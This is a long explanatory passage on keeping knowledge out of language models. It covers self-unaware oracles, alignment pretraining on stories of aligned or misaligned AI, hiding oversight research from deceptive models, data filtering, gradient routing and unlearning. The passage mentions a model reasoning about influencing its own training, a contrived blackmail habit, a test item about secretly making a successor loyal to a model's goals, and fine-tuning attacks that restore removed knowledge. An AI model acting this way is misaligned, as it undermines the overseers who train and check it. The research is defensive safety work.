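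One reply to Casper was that a model trained only on harmless information would be a "rabbit", unable to recognise predators. A model that doesn't know what manipulation looks like is easier to manipulate. Others in the discussion wanted models to understand dishonesty without tending to be dishonest, and one suggested leaving harmful text in the training data, labelled as harmful. Removing knowledge of a behaviour and removing the behaviour itself can require treating the same text in opposite ways, and the experiments on stories about AI below support this.

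### An AI that knows nothing about people

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant called for more work on AI that doesn't model humans. They use "human model" to mean a representation of how people judge things, such as which proposals they will approve, rather than of what people would want after reflection.

Their main argument is that reviewers can judge an AI's work more independently if the AI has no model of humans. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and its reviewers like the design. If the AI knows about transport but not about people, they most likely like it because it is good. If the AI also has an accurate model of the reviewers, it may have shaped the design to please them. They compare this to a student who prepares by studying past exam papers. The higher the student's mark, the less it shows about whether they know the subject.

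Ignorance of people would also make mistakes less dangerous. A bug that reverses an AI's objective could do far more harm if the objective concerns human preferences than if it concerns puzzles. An AI that knows people well is also close to being able to manipulate them. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

Proponents of keeping AI systems ignorant of people acknowledge several difficulties. It isn't clear how an AI that proves theorems but knows nothing of human wishes would make the future better. The AI also learns about people indirectly, because transit systems are built for people to use and even abstract puzzles carry information about whoever set them. An AI that models people may also perform better. Critics point out that people make AI safer partly by supervising how it reasons, and an AI trained under such supervision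 will learn about its supervisors.

This last problem is serious for eliciting latent knowledge. A reporter that knew nothing about people could not simulate them, but the reporter learns from people's answers, which are evidence about what people believe. The training that should make it honest therefore also teaches it what it would need to simulate them.

Kumar and Garrabrant think that an AI should model people either very well or not at all, and that developers should choose early, though they do not claim their arguments settle the matter. They suggest that an AI trained in a virtual world is much less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video. Language models are trained on human text, so they are very far from an AI that does not model people.

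### An oracle that doesn't know it exists

Steven Byrnes proposed a narrower gap in an AI's knowledge in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019). The proposed oracle, an AI that only answers questions, could know everything on the internet and still have no concept of "me". It might learn from the news that an AI project is using a certain supercomputer in Mexico, but it wouldn't conclude that it is that project.

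To find a cure for cancer, the operators would have the system output the least improbable scenario in which somebody discovers one within ten years, rather than ask it for advice. They would then try the treatment described. Byrnes argued that such a system would have no motive to deceive people or protect itself, because it wouldn't know that it was a thing in the world. It could still cause harm by omission. Byrnes imagined asking for a scenario in which "cancer is cured" and getting one in which a plague kills everybody. He thought the operators could catch this by checking how probable the scenario was and asking follow-up questions about side effects.

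The sharpest objection in the comments was that nobody knows how to build a self-unaware system. The commenter thought at least two of Byrnes's three examples could easily become self-aware, because an AI that affects the world will predict it better if it knows about its own effects. Byrnes withdrew the third, an idealised mathematical predictor, because it wasn't obviously correct either. He defended the weaker claim that designers might find a way to keep a system from recording its own operations in its model of the world.

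Another commenter suggested scrubbing all traces of the AI from the data, but thought this was unlikely to work. The commenter's team at a company that sold advertising insights had anonymised its data to the standard required by law, then later found that they could still narrow any record down to about three people. Byrnes agreed that scrubbing the data was very hard, which is why he preferred to block self-knowledge inside the system. An oracle that can read the news will find stories about a famous oracle that cures diseases. Byrnes suggested asking for scenarios in which the discoverers have no access to AI, so the system never has to predict itself.

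Developers have since done the opposite, and routinely tell language models that they are AI assistants. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported in 2026 that the model GLM-5.3 had reasoned, without being asked, about how its actions could affect its later behaviour through training.

### Models that have read little about bad AI

Developers might let a model know that it is an AI but control what it reads about AIs. The internet has many stories about machines that turn on their makers, and a model that expects AIs to behave this way might do so itself. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining language models from scratch with different amounts of such text. It is the most direct experiment on any of the kinds of ignorance discussed here.

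The researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Each version trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then on about 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents in a stage called midtraining. The unfiltered version used the ordinary data. For the filtered version, the researchers used lists of terms to remove general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans, such as the computer HAL 9000. The lists flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, which the researchers replaced with repeats of other documents to keep the total the same.

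The other two versions were trained on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One version's documents described AIs making harmful choices in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AIs making good ones. Language models wrote almost 15 million of these documents as news articles, research papers, lectures, science fiction and film summaries.

The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned but tempting. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The researchers generated 2,671 questions from articles and other popular sources and 1,503 from textbooks. They wrote synthetic documents only for the situations in the article questions, so the textbook questions tested whether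 the effect spread to situations the documents hadn't covered. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any post-training.

| Version | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions, while adding good examples reduced them by 36 and 34. Doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. Adding stories of misaligned AI made little difference on the article questions and none on the textbook questions, perhaps because the ordinary data already contained many such stories.

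The model trained on good examples kept its advantage after all four versions went through the same post-training, which included examples of safe behaviour. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the unfiltered model. Oddly, the model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI also ended up better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model exposed to a lot of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

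Good examples were also quick to add. When the researchers put them only into the last 1% of training, the post-trained model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples were spread throughout. Across seven tests of general ability, the unfiltered model averaged 0.49 after post-training, the filtered one 0.48, and the models with good examples between 0.45 and 0.47. Filtering therefore reduced ability slightly less than adding good examples did, but it also reduced misaligned choices much less.

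Tice and colleagues think the filtered model did worse because its training data had few examples of an AI facing a difficult choice. Their good examples often described an AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it, with reasons. That fits the complaint about the rabbit. The filter also removed most discussion of AI, good and bad, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed only the stories about misaligned AI.

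Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and these models were too small for long tasks. Each training run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so the researchers trained each version only once and couldn't measure how much results vary by chance. The gap between 45% and 9% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the drop in general ability is small enough that chance might explain part of it.

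Replacing bad examples also worked better than deleting them in fine-tuning at Google DeepMind. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted habits that a version of Gemini had picked up from example answers written by another model. The habits included confusion about dates and, in a contrived scenario, blackmail. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the examples didn't remove either habit, but having a different model write the answers removed both.

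In the online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one of the researchers said they did not expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI, because models would then understand AI much less well and so be worse at helping with alignment research and advising policymakers.

### A model that hasn't read the research on controlling it

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, proposed a smaller deletion to keep a deceptive AI from knowing how its developers train and check it. He suggested removing research on machine learning and alignment from the training data, along with the forums that discuss it. The material is concentrated in a few places, and he guessed that removing the main forums and machine-learning preprints would eliminate about 80% of it. Some forum authors already mark their posts with a special string so that developers can exclude them, but this depends on each author adding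 it.

The first of four counterarguments Millidge answered was that many developers plan to use AI for alignment research, which requires it to know the field. He replied that they could pretrain a model without this knowledge, test whether it was safe, and only then fine-tune a specialised version on the research. He thought the most sensitive material, such as the exact tests, should stay hidden even from that version. Fine-tuning is a weak way to add facts, however. A model that passes safety tests while ignorant might also behave differently once it knows how people oversee it, a problem that Cannell's simboxes share.

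The second objection was that the deletion might make models less capable in general. Some evidence suggests that training on computer code improves reasoning, and research papers might do the same. Millidge doubted this, at least for the forums. He expected almost no loss and thought developers should accept any there was. The third objection was that developers are running short of good text. He had little sympathy for this, because alignment research is a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens used in training, and developers already discard good text for legal reasons.

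The last objection was that the filter would miss some documents, and a superintelligent AI could work out the rest. Millidge conceded that this might be true, but he thought ignorance would probably make some difference and favoured filtering because its drawbacks were so small. His reply is reasonable for models that aren't superintelligent, but it depends on whether the drawbacks are as small as he guessed and on how much the AI can learn about its overseers after training, for example from a search engine.

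Cameron Tice, who led the work on stories about AI, returned to the idea in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them* (2026), partly because of GLM-5.3's reasoning about its own training. Tice's version is narrower than Millidge's, covering only specific information about training environments, tests and oversight methods, and only for potentially dangerous models. A model could still read about AI in general, including misaligned AI. Tice was confident that this would be somewhat useful, but admitted that the case relied heavily on intuition and conceptual argument, and wanted more experiments before making a formal recommendation.

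### Different gaps for different jobs

Fabien Roger, who devised the split-facts test with Aghyad Deeb, wanted developers to be able to choose, after training, which knowledge to remove from a model. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), he imagined training one model and then making several versions, each without the dangerous knowledge its job doesn't require. Most versions would lose their knowledge of software flaws, but one used for cybersecurity would keep it.

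Roger distinguished between knowledge that an AI could rediscover by thinking and knowledge that it hardly could. The second kind includes virology and facts about the AI's situation, such as who runs the company that made it. But an AI could probably work out how a misaligned AI might gain power, and it could find new software flaws. Removing knowledge that the AI could rediscover would still help if people monitor its written reasoning, because it would have to rediscover that knowledge where they can see it.

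Removing knowledge can't let an AI help students with hacking exercises while stopping it from helping criminals with the same skills. It also can't stop an AI from relearning something that appears in a prompt. Roger expected these limitations to grow as AI became more capable, and did not think removal would reduce the danger from a radically superintelligent AI. He intended it for the period when AIs are already dangerous but can't yet easily replace the knowledge they have lost.

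Roger and Millidge considered replacing the removed knowledge with falsehoods, so that a misaligned model couldn't tell which of its beliefs to trust. Roger warned that users might get the false answers, outsiders could compile a list of them, and a company that lies to its AI would find it harder to make promises the AI has reason to believe.

A commenter imagined removing all knowledge of Harry Potter from a model with a magical scalpel. This might leave "a giant HP-shaped hole", and a little retraining on the books could bring all the knowledge back. Roger and Deeb's test would then wrongly indicate that the knowledge had never been removed. A model that lacked only knowledge of microphones would have the same kind of hole.

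Roger didn't think the test was too strict. If a little retraining can restore the removed knowledge, he argued, a person misusing the model might do the same, and so might a misaligned model that noticed what was missing. He gave the example of a model in which somebody had replaced every fact about Harry Potter with its opposite, so that anyone who noticed could recover the facts by reversing its answers.

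## Can knowledge be kept out of a model while it is trained?

Developers can keep knowledge out of a model during training in two ways. Data filtering deletes texts, or parts of texts, about a subject before the model trains on them. Localisation lets the model train on those texts but steers what it learns from them into chosen weights, which the developers later delete. Researchers have tried both on broad subjects such as virology and medicine, in models far smaller than today's leading ones. Both worked fairly well.

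### Building a filter

To filter a training set, a developer defines the category and builds a classifier, a program that scores how likely a text is to belong to it. The developer then deletes every text that scores above a chosen threshold and trains the model on the rest.

Researchers often use a test to define the category of knowledge they want to keep out. O'Brien and colleagues wanted models that were ignorant of biological threats, so they started with 24,453 scientific papers that the WMDP-Bio team had collected. WMDP-Bio is a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself, and the team wrote questions from some of those papers. Rathi and Radford decided what counted as medicine mostly by looking at the topics in the medical exams they planned to use, so they included neurology and medical devices but excluded psychiatry and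 childcare.

This is convenient, but it favours the filter, because the test covers the same topics the developers wanted to delete. No exam or set of papers defines the subject of microphones, so a developer would have to write a definition and decide whether it included hearing aids, telephones and the human ear.

O'Brien and colleagues' classifier starts with a list of suspicious terms. They had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 of the papers, then check that each was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances in their collection of biology papers were in the target papers. This left 6,178 terms, such as "canarypox virus" and "viral evolution". A simple text search flags any document that contains two or more of them. A small language model, which the researchers trained on almost 200,000 labelled documents, can then examine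 the flagged documents more closely.

The threshold greatly affects how much text the filter deletes. On the data for midtraining, the shorter stage after pretraining, the list alone removed 9.4% of documents. Adding the small model with a threshold of about 0.01, so that a 1% chance of belonging to the category was enough for deletion, reduced this to 5.0%. A threshold of 0.5 reduced it to 2.0%.

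Filters can fail by missing target documents or by deleting harmless ones. In one test by O'Brien and colleagues, the list of terms caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. They accepted this because they preferred deleting too much to deleting too little. The whole process added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

### What filtered models still know

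O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their strong filter used only the list of terms and deleted 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. Their weak filter worked the same way in pretraining but also used the small model in midtraining.

Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, where chance is 25%, so a high score doesn't prove that a model knows the material. The researchers therefore removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that never shows the model the options side by side and instead checks which answer it rates most probable. The table gives accuracy on both versions and an average over four tests of general ability.

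| Model | Multiple choice | Options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models scored about as well as chance when the options were hidden, but well above chance on multiple choice, perhaps because they were still good at eliminating unlikely options. Their general ability hardly changed.

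The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the target papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid those safeguards in the other models.

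O'Brien and colleagues don't think 10,000 steps is a lot. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect the bigger obstacle to be finding good text to train on, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. In the vault scheme, the owner supplies the recordings, so that obstacle wouldn't keep the AI from learning about microphones.

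They also tried adding falsehoods, as Roger and Millidge had considered. They had a language model rewrite the target papers with subtle or blatant errors, then mixed the altered papers into the midtraining data. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

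Anthropic's filtering experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data of a model they describe only as medium-sized. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They report this as a 33% reduction because accuracy fell from 8.7 points above chance to 5.8. The unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the experiment couldn't have shown a large drop. They found no significant loss in general knowledge, science, code or prose. They don't report what share of the data they deleted, and they left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

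Chen and colleagues compared classifiers for filtering weapons information out of training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, applying rules they had written for what counted, did best on their test documents, slightly ahead of a much smaller model fine-tuned for the job. Claude was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they filtered with the small model and, in one version, used Claude as a second check. The model trained on data from that version did slightly better on weapons questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues think this may be because their test documents, which a language model had written, didn't resemble real web pages. A classifier's score on a test set may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will filter real training data.

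### Deleting words instead of documents

Many documents mention a subject only in passing. When Rathi and Radford scored a large set of educational web pages for medical content, about 77% of the pages had at least one medical word. A filter that deletes whole documents will therefore either remove a lot of harmless text or let a lot of medical text through. Their document filter flagged 18% of pages, and only half the words on those pages were medical.

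Their alternative is to filter individual tokens. This requires labels on single words, which are hard to obtain. To produce them, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. They picked out 600 medical features in a Google model and labelled a word as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. Neighbouring words counted even if they activated the features only weakly, so that the whole of "insert the catheter" would be labelled and not just "catheter". They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels, which needs less compute to process the full training set.

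One study tested two ways of filtering tokens (words or parts of words) labelled as medical. Masking leaves the tokens in the text but skips them when calculating the model's error, so the model reads them without learning to predict them. Removal also replaces each one with a placeholder. The study trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, and one set of experiments varied the share of tokens filtered from 3% to 50%. When both methods reduced medical knowledge by the same amount, filtering tokens harmed the model's knowledge of biology less than filtering whole documents.

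For the largest model, removing tokens caused a compute slowdown of more than 7,000 times on medical text, compared with about 30 times for document filtering. All the filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced biology scores and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

The models' ignorance shows in their written answers. Asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with masking blamed bullying, peer pressure and social media. The model trained with removal explained the difference between a cold and Covid in terms of temperature. Both models answered rather than declining, using whatever ordinary meanings of the words they had learned.

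Filtering also has to start early. Starting it 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. The model trained with removal needed 13 times as many tokens as one treated with unlearning, and the model trained with masking needed three times as many. The model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found. The two studies used different unlearning methods and measured recovery differently, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

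Filtered models could still tell medical words from other words. Rathi and Radford could read the distinction from the models' internal activity almost as accurately as in the unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as the models grew. After training to refuse medical questions, the model filtered by removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many more ordinary questions. The researchers think it had learned to separate words it had trained on from words it hadn't. That ability is useful for safety training, but it is a problem for the microphone proposal, which depends on the AI treating a removed sensor like an invented one.

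Filtering words works better than filtering documents for removing knowledge of microphones, since most mentions of them are in passing. But suppose a novel contains the sentence "She hid the microphone under the table and heard every word from the van." If the filter replaces only the word "microphone", the remaining text still describes somebody hiding an object under a table and then hearing every word from a van. Thousands of sentences like this would describe the device quite well without naming it. The filter would have to remove the second half of the sentence too, even though none of its words are specific to microphones.

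### Steering knowledge into weights that developers can delete

Localisation lets developers keep the text in the training data but changes which weights learn from it. For each batch of text, a training algorithm calculates a gradient for every weight, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the model's error. It then moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error, so a weight *w* becomes *w* − *ηg*, where *g* is the gradient and *η* sets the size of the step.

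*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced gradient routing, which multiplies each weight's update by a mask *m* that depends on both the weight and the text. The weight *w* then becomes *w* − *ηmg*, where *η* is the learning rate and *g* is the gradient. If *m* is 1, the weight learns normally, and if *m* is 0, it learns nothing from that text. The model still uses all its weights to make the prediction. In practice, Cloud and colleagues mask the signals used to calculate the gradients rather than the gradients themselves, but the aim is the same.

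One of their early tests used a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraws them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the second half. Another network, trained to redraw every digit from the second half alone, could draw 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for each digit from 0 to 4, so the second half held very little information about those digits.

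"Gradient Routing" describes a language model with 303 million parameters in which the training updates for a single word, "California", were routed to one internal channel. After training, the words most closely aligned with that channel also included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, although their updates had not been routed there. The paper uses the term absorption for this tendency of unlabelled knowledge to gather in the same place as related labelled text. Absorption is the main reason to prefer localising knowledge to filtering the training data, because a developer who could label all the relevant text perfectly could simply remove it before training.

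Absorption might help remove knowledge of microphones by capturing passing mentions that a classifier misses, but it might also capture knowledge of telephones, radio or the physics of sound. A developer can choose which text to route but can't directly control how far absorption spreads.

Selective Gradient Masking is an improved version of gradient routing. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) masked the weights' own gradients, which does less damage to the rest of the model and lets less of the unwanted knowledge end up there. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which pass information between words, and 64 of the 2,048 neurons for Spanish.

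On text labelled as Spanish, the whole network predicted the next word, but only the reserved weights were updated. For a quarter of the English text, the researchers switched the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. All other text, including any unlabelled Spanish, trained the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

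They then applied the method to biology in a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. For comparison, they trained one model without those articles and another that also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general ability, the model trained with gradient masking was worse at biology than either filtered model, presumably because articles outside the biology category also contain some biology. Gradient masking also slightly weakened the model's general ability, by about as much as a 5% cut in training computation would.

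Knowledge of biology also took a long time to return. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a mix of biology and other articles until it matched an ordinary model on biology. The model trained with gradient masking took 350 steps, the same as the model trained on more strictly filtered data. The model trained without biology articles took 325 steps, and a model treated with unlearning took 50.

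### Modules that developers can switch on and off

A filtered model has one fixed set of abilities. If a developer wants a version with virology knowledge for a vetted laboratory and one without it for everyone else, filtering requires two training runs. Roland and colleagues designed GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) to produce many versions from one run.

GRAM adds a module for each sensitive domain, made up of a small group of extra neurons in every layer of the network. The rest of the network is the core. When the model trains on virology text, it predicts with both the core and the virology module. The module always learns from that text, but the core learns from it only sometimes. When the model trains on general text, the core always learns, and occasionally one randomly chosen module is active too, so that the core works well with or without the modules. To remove the model's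 knowledge of virology, the developer deletes the virology module.

The main test of GRAM used models with 800 million parameters. The general data was 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The sensitive data covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each domain had about 40 million tokens, roughly 0.25% of the general data. Each module had a tenth as many neurons as the core. The core learned from about half the batches of sensitive text, so GRAM didn't keep that text out of the core completely.

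Deleting a module from a model trained with GRAM reduced ability in that module's domain about as much as filtering the domain out of the training data, and general ability stayed close to that of a model trained on everything. The removed knowledge was also about as hard to restore with a short period of fine-tuning as it was in filtered models. Filtering needed five training runs to produce the five versions compared, while GRAM needed one.

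GRAM's four modules can each be on or off, which gives sixteen possible versions of the model. Roland and colleagues tested whether the modules work together by switching on all four, a combination that never occurred in training. The model performed as well on virology as it did with the virology module alone. An alternative approach trains a core on filtered data and then adds a small set of extra weights for each domain. It matched GRAM in the main test but got worse when all four sets were active. As a GRAM module's strength was raised from zero to one, the model's ability in that domain returned gradually, and its general ability was unaffected.

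They then trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training data in proportion. With both filtering and GRAM, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects. Roland and colleagues suggest this is because a small model improves on virology papers mostly by learning ordinary English, which the general text also teaches. On this explanation, a larger model has already learned the English, so more of its remaining progress depends on virology itself, which general text doesn't teach.

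These results are relative, however. Roland and colleagues caution that the bigger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, which is what matters if a developer wants to stop people from using a model to build a weapon. Their fine-tuning test also becomes weaker as models grow, because they used about half a million tokens at every size, a much smaller share of a large model's training than of a small one's.

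There is also reason for caution because the researchers trained the 2-billion- and 5-billion-parameter models only once, and at the largest size GRAM's result on the retained domain was out of line with the others. They haven't tested whether post-training would preserve the separation between the core and the modules. For the vault, GRAM would at least let a developer compare the same model with and without knowledge of microphones, which could help test whether the ignorance makes any difference.

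### What happens when labels are wrong

Filtering works less well when the classifier mislabels texts. The model still learns from relevant texts the classifier misses, and it doesn't learn from harmless texts the classifier wrongly flags.

Rathi and Radford tested how much such errors weaken filtering by randomly flipping some of their classifier's labels. Filtering lost effectiveness quickly as errors increased from a low level, and more slowly once the labels were already poor. Even their best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. They found that a poor classifier can still work if the developer sets the threshold low and deletes far more text than necessary, because a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from the remaining text. But deleting so much makes the model worse at everything for a given amount of training, and the approach assumes that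 plenty of other text covers those subjects.

Coarse labels hurt filtering less than random errors did. When Rathi and Radford gave every word the label of its whole sentence or document, classifiers trained on those labels filtered almost as well. Classifiers for single words also improved on imperfect labels from a weaker model, but classifiers for documents didn't. These results help developers who can label text only roughly, but not those whose labels consistently miss part of the category.

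Localisation tolerates missed texts much better than filtering does. In the bilingual experiment, Shilov and colleagues left 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, which amounted to 144 million tokens. They estimated that, after they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. With filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million. The share of unlabelled Spanish that the rest of the network learned also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

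The gradients may explain this. Early in training, the labelled Spanish stories train the reserved weights to handle the language. Those weights then contribute much of the model's prediction on unlabelled Spanish stories, so they receive much larger updates from these than from English stories. As they learn more Spanish, they take up more of what the model learns from later Spanish stories. Shilov and colleagues note, however, that the rest of the network received updates of similar size from both languages. They think the direction of the updates probably matters too, but they didn't measure it.

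Roland and colleagues ran a harsher test on their more realistic data by hiding half of the labels. They treated unlabelled text as general text when filtering, and trained the core and all the modules on it for GRAM. The compute ratio on removed domains was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM, so GRAM removed considerably more knowledge. The alternative with separately trained additions also had a ratio of 0.85, because its core, like the filtered model, had trained on the unlabelled text.

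In that test the labels were missing at random, so the labelled half was a fair sample of the whole. Real classifiers miss particular kinds of text. A classifier for microphones would probably find the engineering manuals and miss the spy novels, and a module that had learned mostly from manuals might not absorb a scene in which someone eavesdrops from a van. Roland and colleagues list such errors among the questions that still need study. The Wikipedia experiment is more reassuring because its labels came from a real classifier, but it covered biology, a subject with its own articles and vocabulary.

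It is also unclear whether missed texts will be more or less of a problem for larger models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, but they warn that this could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. Shilov and colleagues are more worried about filtering, citing research which found that the number of deliberately planted documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If accidentally missed documents work the same way, larger models will require more accurate classifiers. Classifiers may also get harder to build, because Rathi and Radford labeled their data using models much more capable than the ones they were training, and the developer of a leading model has no such model to use.

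### Use in released models

Some filtering is already common. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. None gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering had worked. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a released model is ignorant of a subject because of filtering or just refuses to discuss it. O'Brien and colleagues released their own filtered models for other researchers to study, but these experimental models are weaker than other open models of the same size.

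Localisation is at an earlier stage. In July 2026, Anthropic said that it hadn't used GRAM in any production model and wasn't sure it ever would. Roland and colleagues expect that adding it to full-scale training would take considerable effort and introduce complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. Rathi and Radford suggest a simpler arrangement, in which the public gets a filtered model and trusted users get a version trained further on the missing material. Most of filtering's effect comes from the early part of training, so they think a developer could restore the knowledge with fairly little compute, though an attacker would still need a lot.

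## Can knowledge be removed from a model that already has it?

Developers have to plan filtering and localisation before they train a model. If they later find that the model knows too much, they must either train a new one or try unlearning. Unlearning takes little compute and can lower a model's scores on the target subject almost to chance, but in most experiments a few dozen steps of further training bring the knowledge back. The most durable results have come from a slower method that trains a new network on the outputs of the unlearned one.

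### What unlearning optimises

*K-Bench* (2026) sorts unlearning methods into two families. Some leave the weights alone and intervene while the model is answering, for example by corrupting the prompt or filtering the model's reasoning. These methods can only suppress knowledge, since the weights don't change. The others train the model further, usually to minimise a loss with two parts:

*L*(*θ*) = *F*(*θ*) + *αR*(*θ*)

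Here *θ* stands for the model's weights. The forget loss *F* falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain loss *R* rises if the model's behaviour on the retain set changes. *α* balances the two losses. If it is too small, training badly damages the model, and if too large, the model forgets nothing.

The simplest choice of *F* is the prediction error with its sign reversed, so training makes the model worse at predicting the forget set. Another choice pushes the model towards giving every next word the same probability. For *R*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, use the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, between the original and changed models' predictions. They call the whole aim "output suppression", which is accurate because a model can satisfy this objective perfectly and still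 have the knowledge in its weights.

### Forgetting Harry Potter

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Meta's Llama2-7b forget the Harry Potter books. They explain why they didn't just reverse the loss, which would penalise the model for predicting the books' text correctly. Suppose the books contain the line "Hello. My name is Harry." A model that predicts "Harry" here is mostly using its knowledge of English, so penalising it would damage its understanding of "my name is". Penalising "Ron" as the name of Harry's best friend would take many steps to change the answer, and the model would then switch to "Hermione".

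They tried instead to estimate what a model that had never read the books would predict. First they trained a copy of the model further on the books, which made it more inclined to bring up Harry Potter. Any word that the copy favoured more than the original did was probably specific to the books, so they lowered its score:

*v*(generic) = *v*(original) − *α* · max(0, *v*(copy) − *v*(original))

Each *v* is the list of scores a model gives to possible next words. The researchers also had GPT-4 write a dictionary of about 1,500 terms with bland substitutes, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch", and recorded the model's predictions on the substituted text. They then fine-tuned the model to give these generic predictions in response to the original text.

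Removing the knowledge took about one hour on a single chip, compared with 184,000 chip-hours to pretrain the model. When asked who Harry Potter was, the new model described him as a British actor, writer and director. Its largest drop in score on seven tests of general ability was from 0.439 to 0.416.

Eldan and Russinovich put the model online and invited people to try to recover the erased knowledge. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that much of it remained. GPT-4's ratings of how familiar the model's writing was with the books, the original measure, had fallen by 77%. But the model answered trivia questions about Harry Potter about as well as before, and slightly better when it had to write short answers. The familiarity score overstated the erasure because a model could score high only by using words like "Hogwarts", which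 the fine-tuning had taught it to avoid. On easy two-option questions, a simple classifier could identify the correct answer from the model's internal activity as accurately as it could from the original model's. Further fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the books, brought the model's familiarity score close to the original's.

### Scrambling the model's internal activity

Later methods aimed at whole domains. One of the most common is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the work that introduced the WMDP questions. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer turns the text into a long list of numbers called activations. RMU picks one layer and trains the model with these losses:

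*F* = average of ‖*h*(*x*) − *cu*‖² over the forget set

*R* = average of ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖² over the retain set

Here *h*(*x*) is the layer's activations for a text *x* in the model being trained, *h*₀(*x*) is the original model's activations for the same text, *u* is a random direction and *c* is a number that sets how far to push. On a text about viruses, the activations move towards a meaningless point, so the later layers get no useful information. On other texts, the activations stay where they were. An earlier version used the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at" a subject and "You are an expert at" it instead of a random direction.

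RMU's retain set is general Wikipedia text. Its developers had also collected harmless biology papers, but the method worked better without them, because training on nearby subjects tended to teach the model the removed knowledge again. A developer who wanted to remove knowledge of microphones but keep knowledge of telephones might have the same problem, since texts about telephones contain a lot about microphones.

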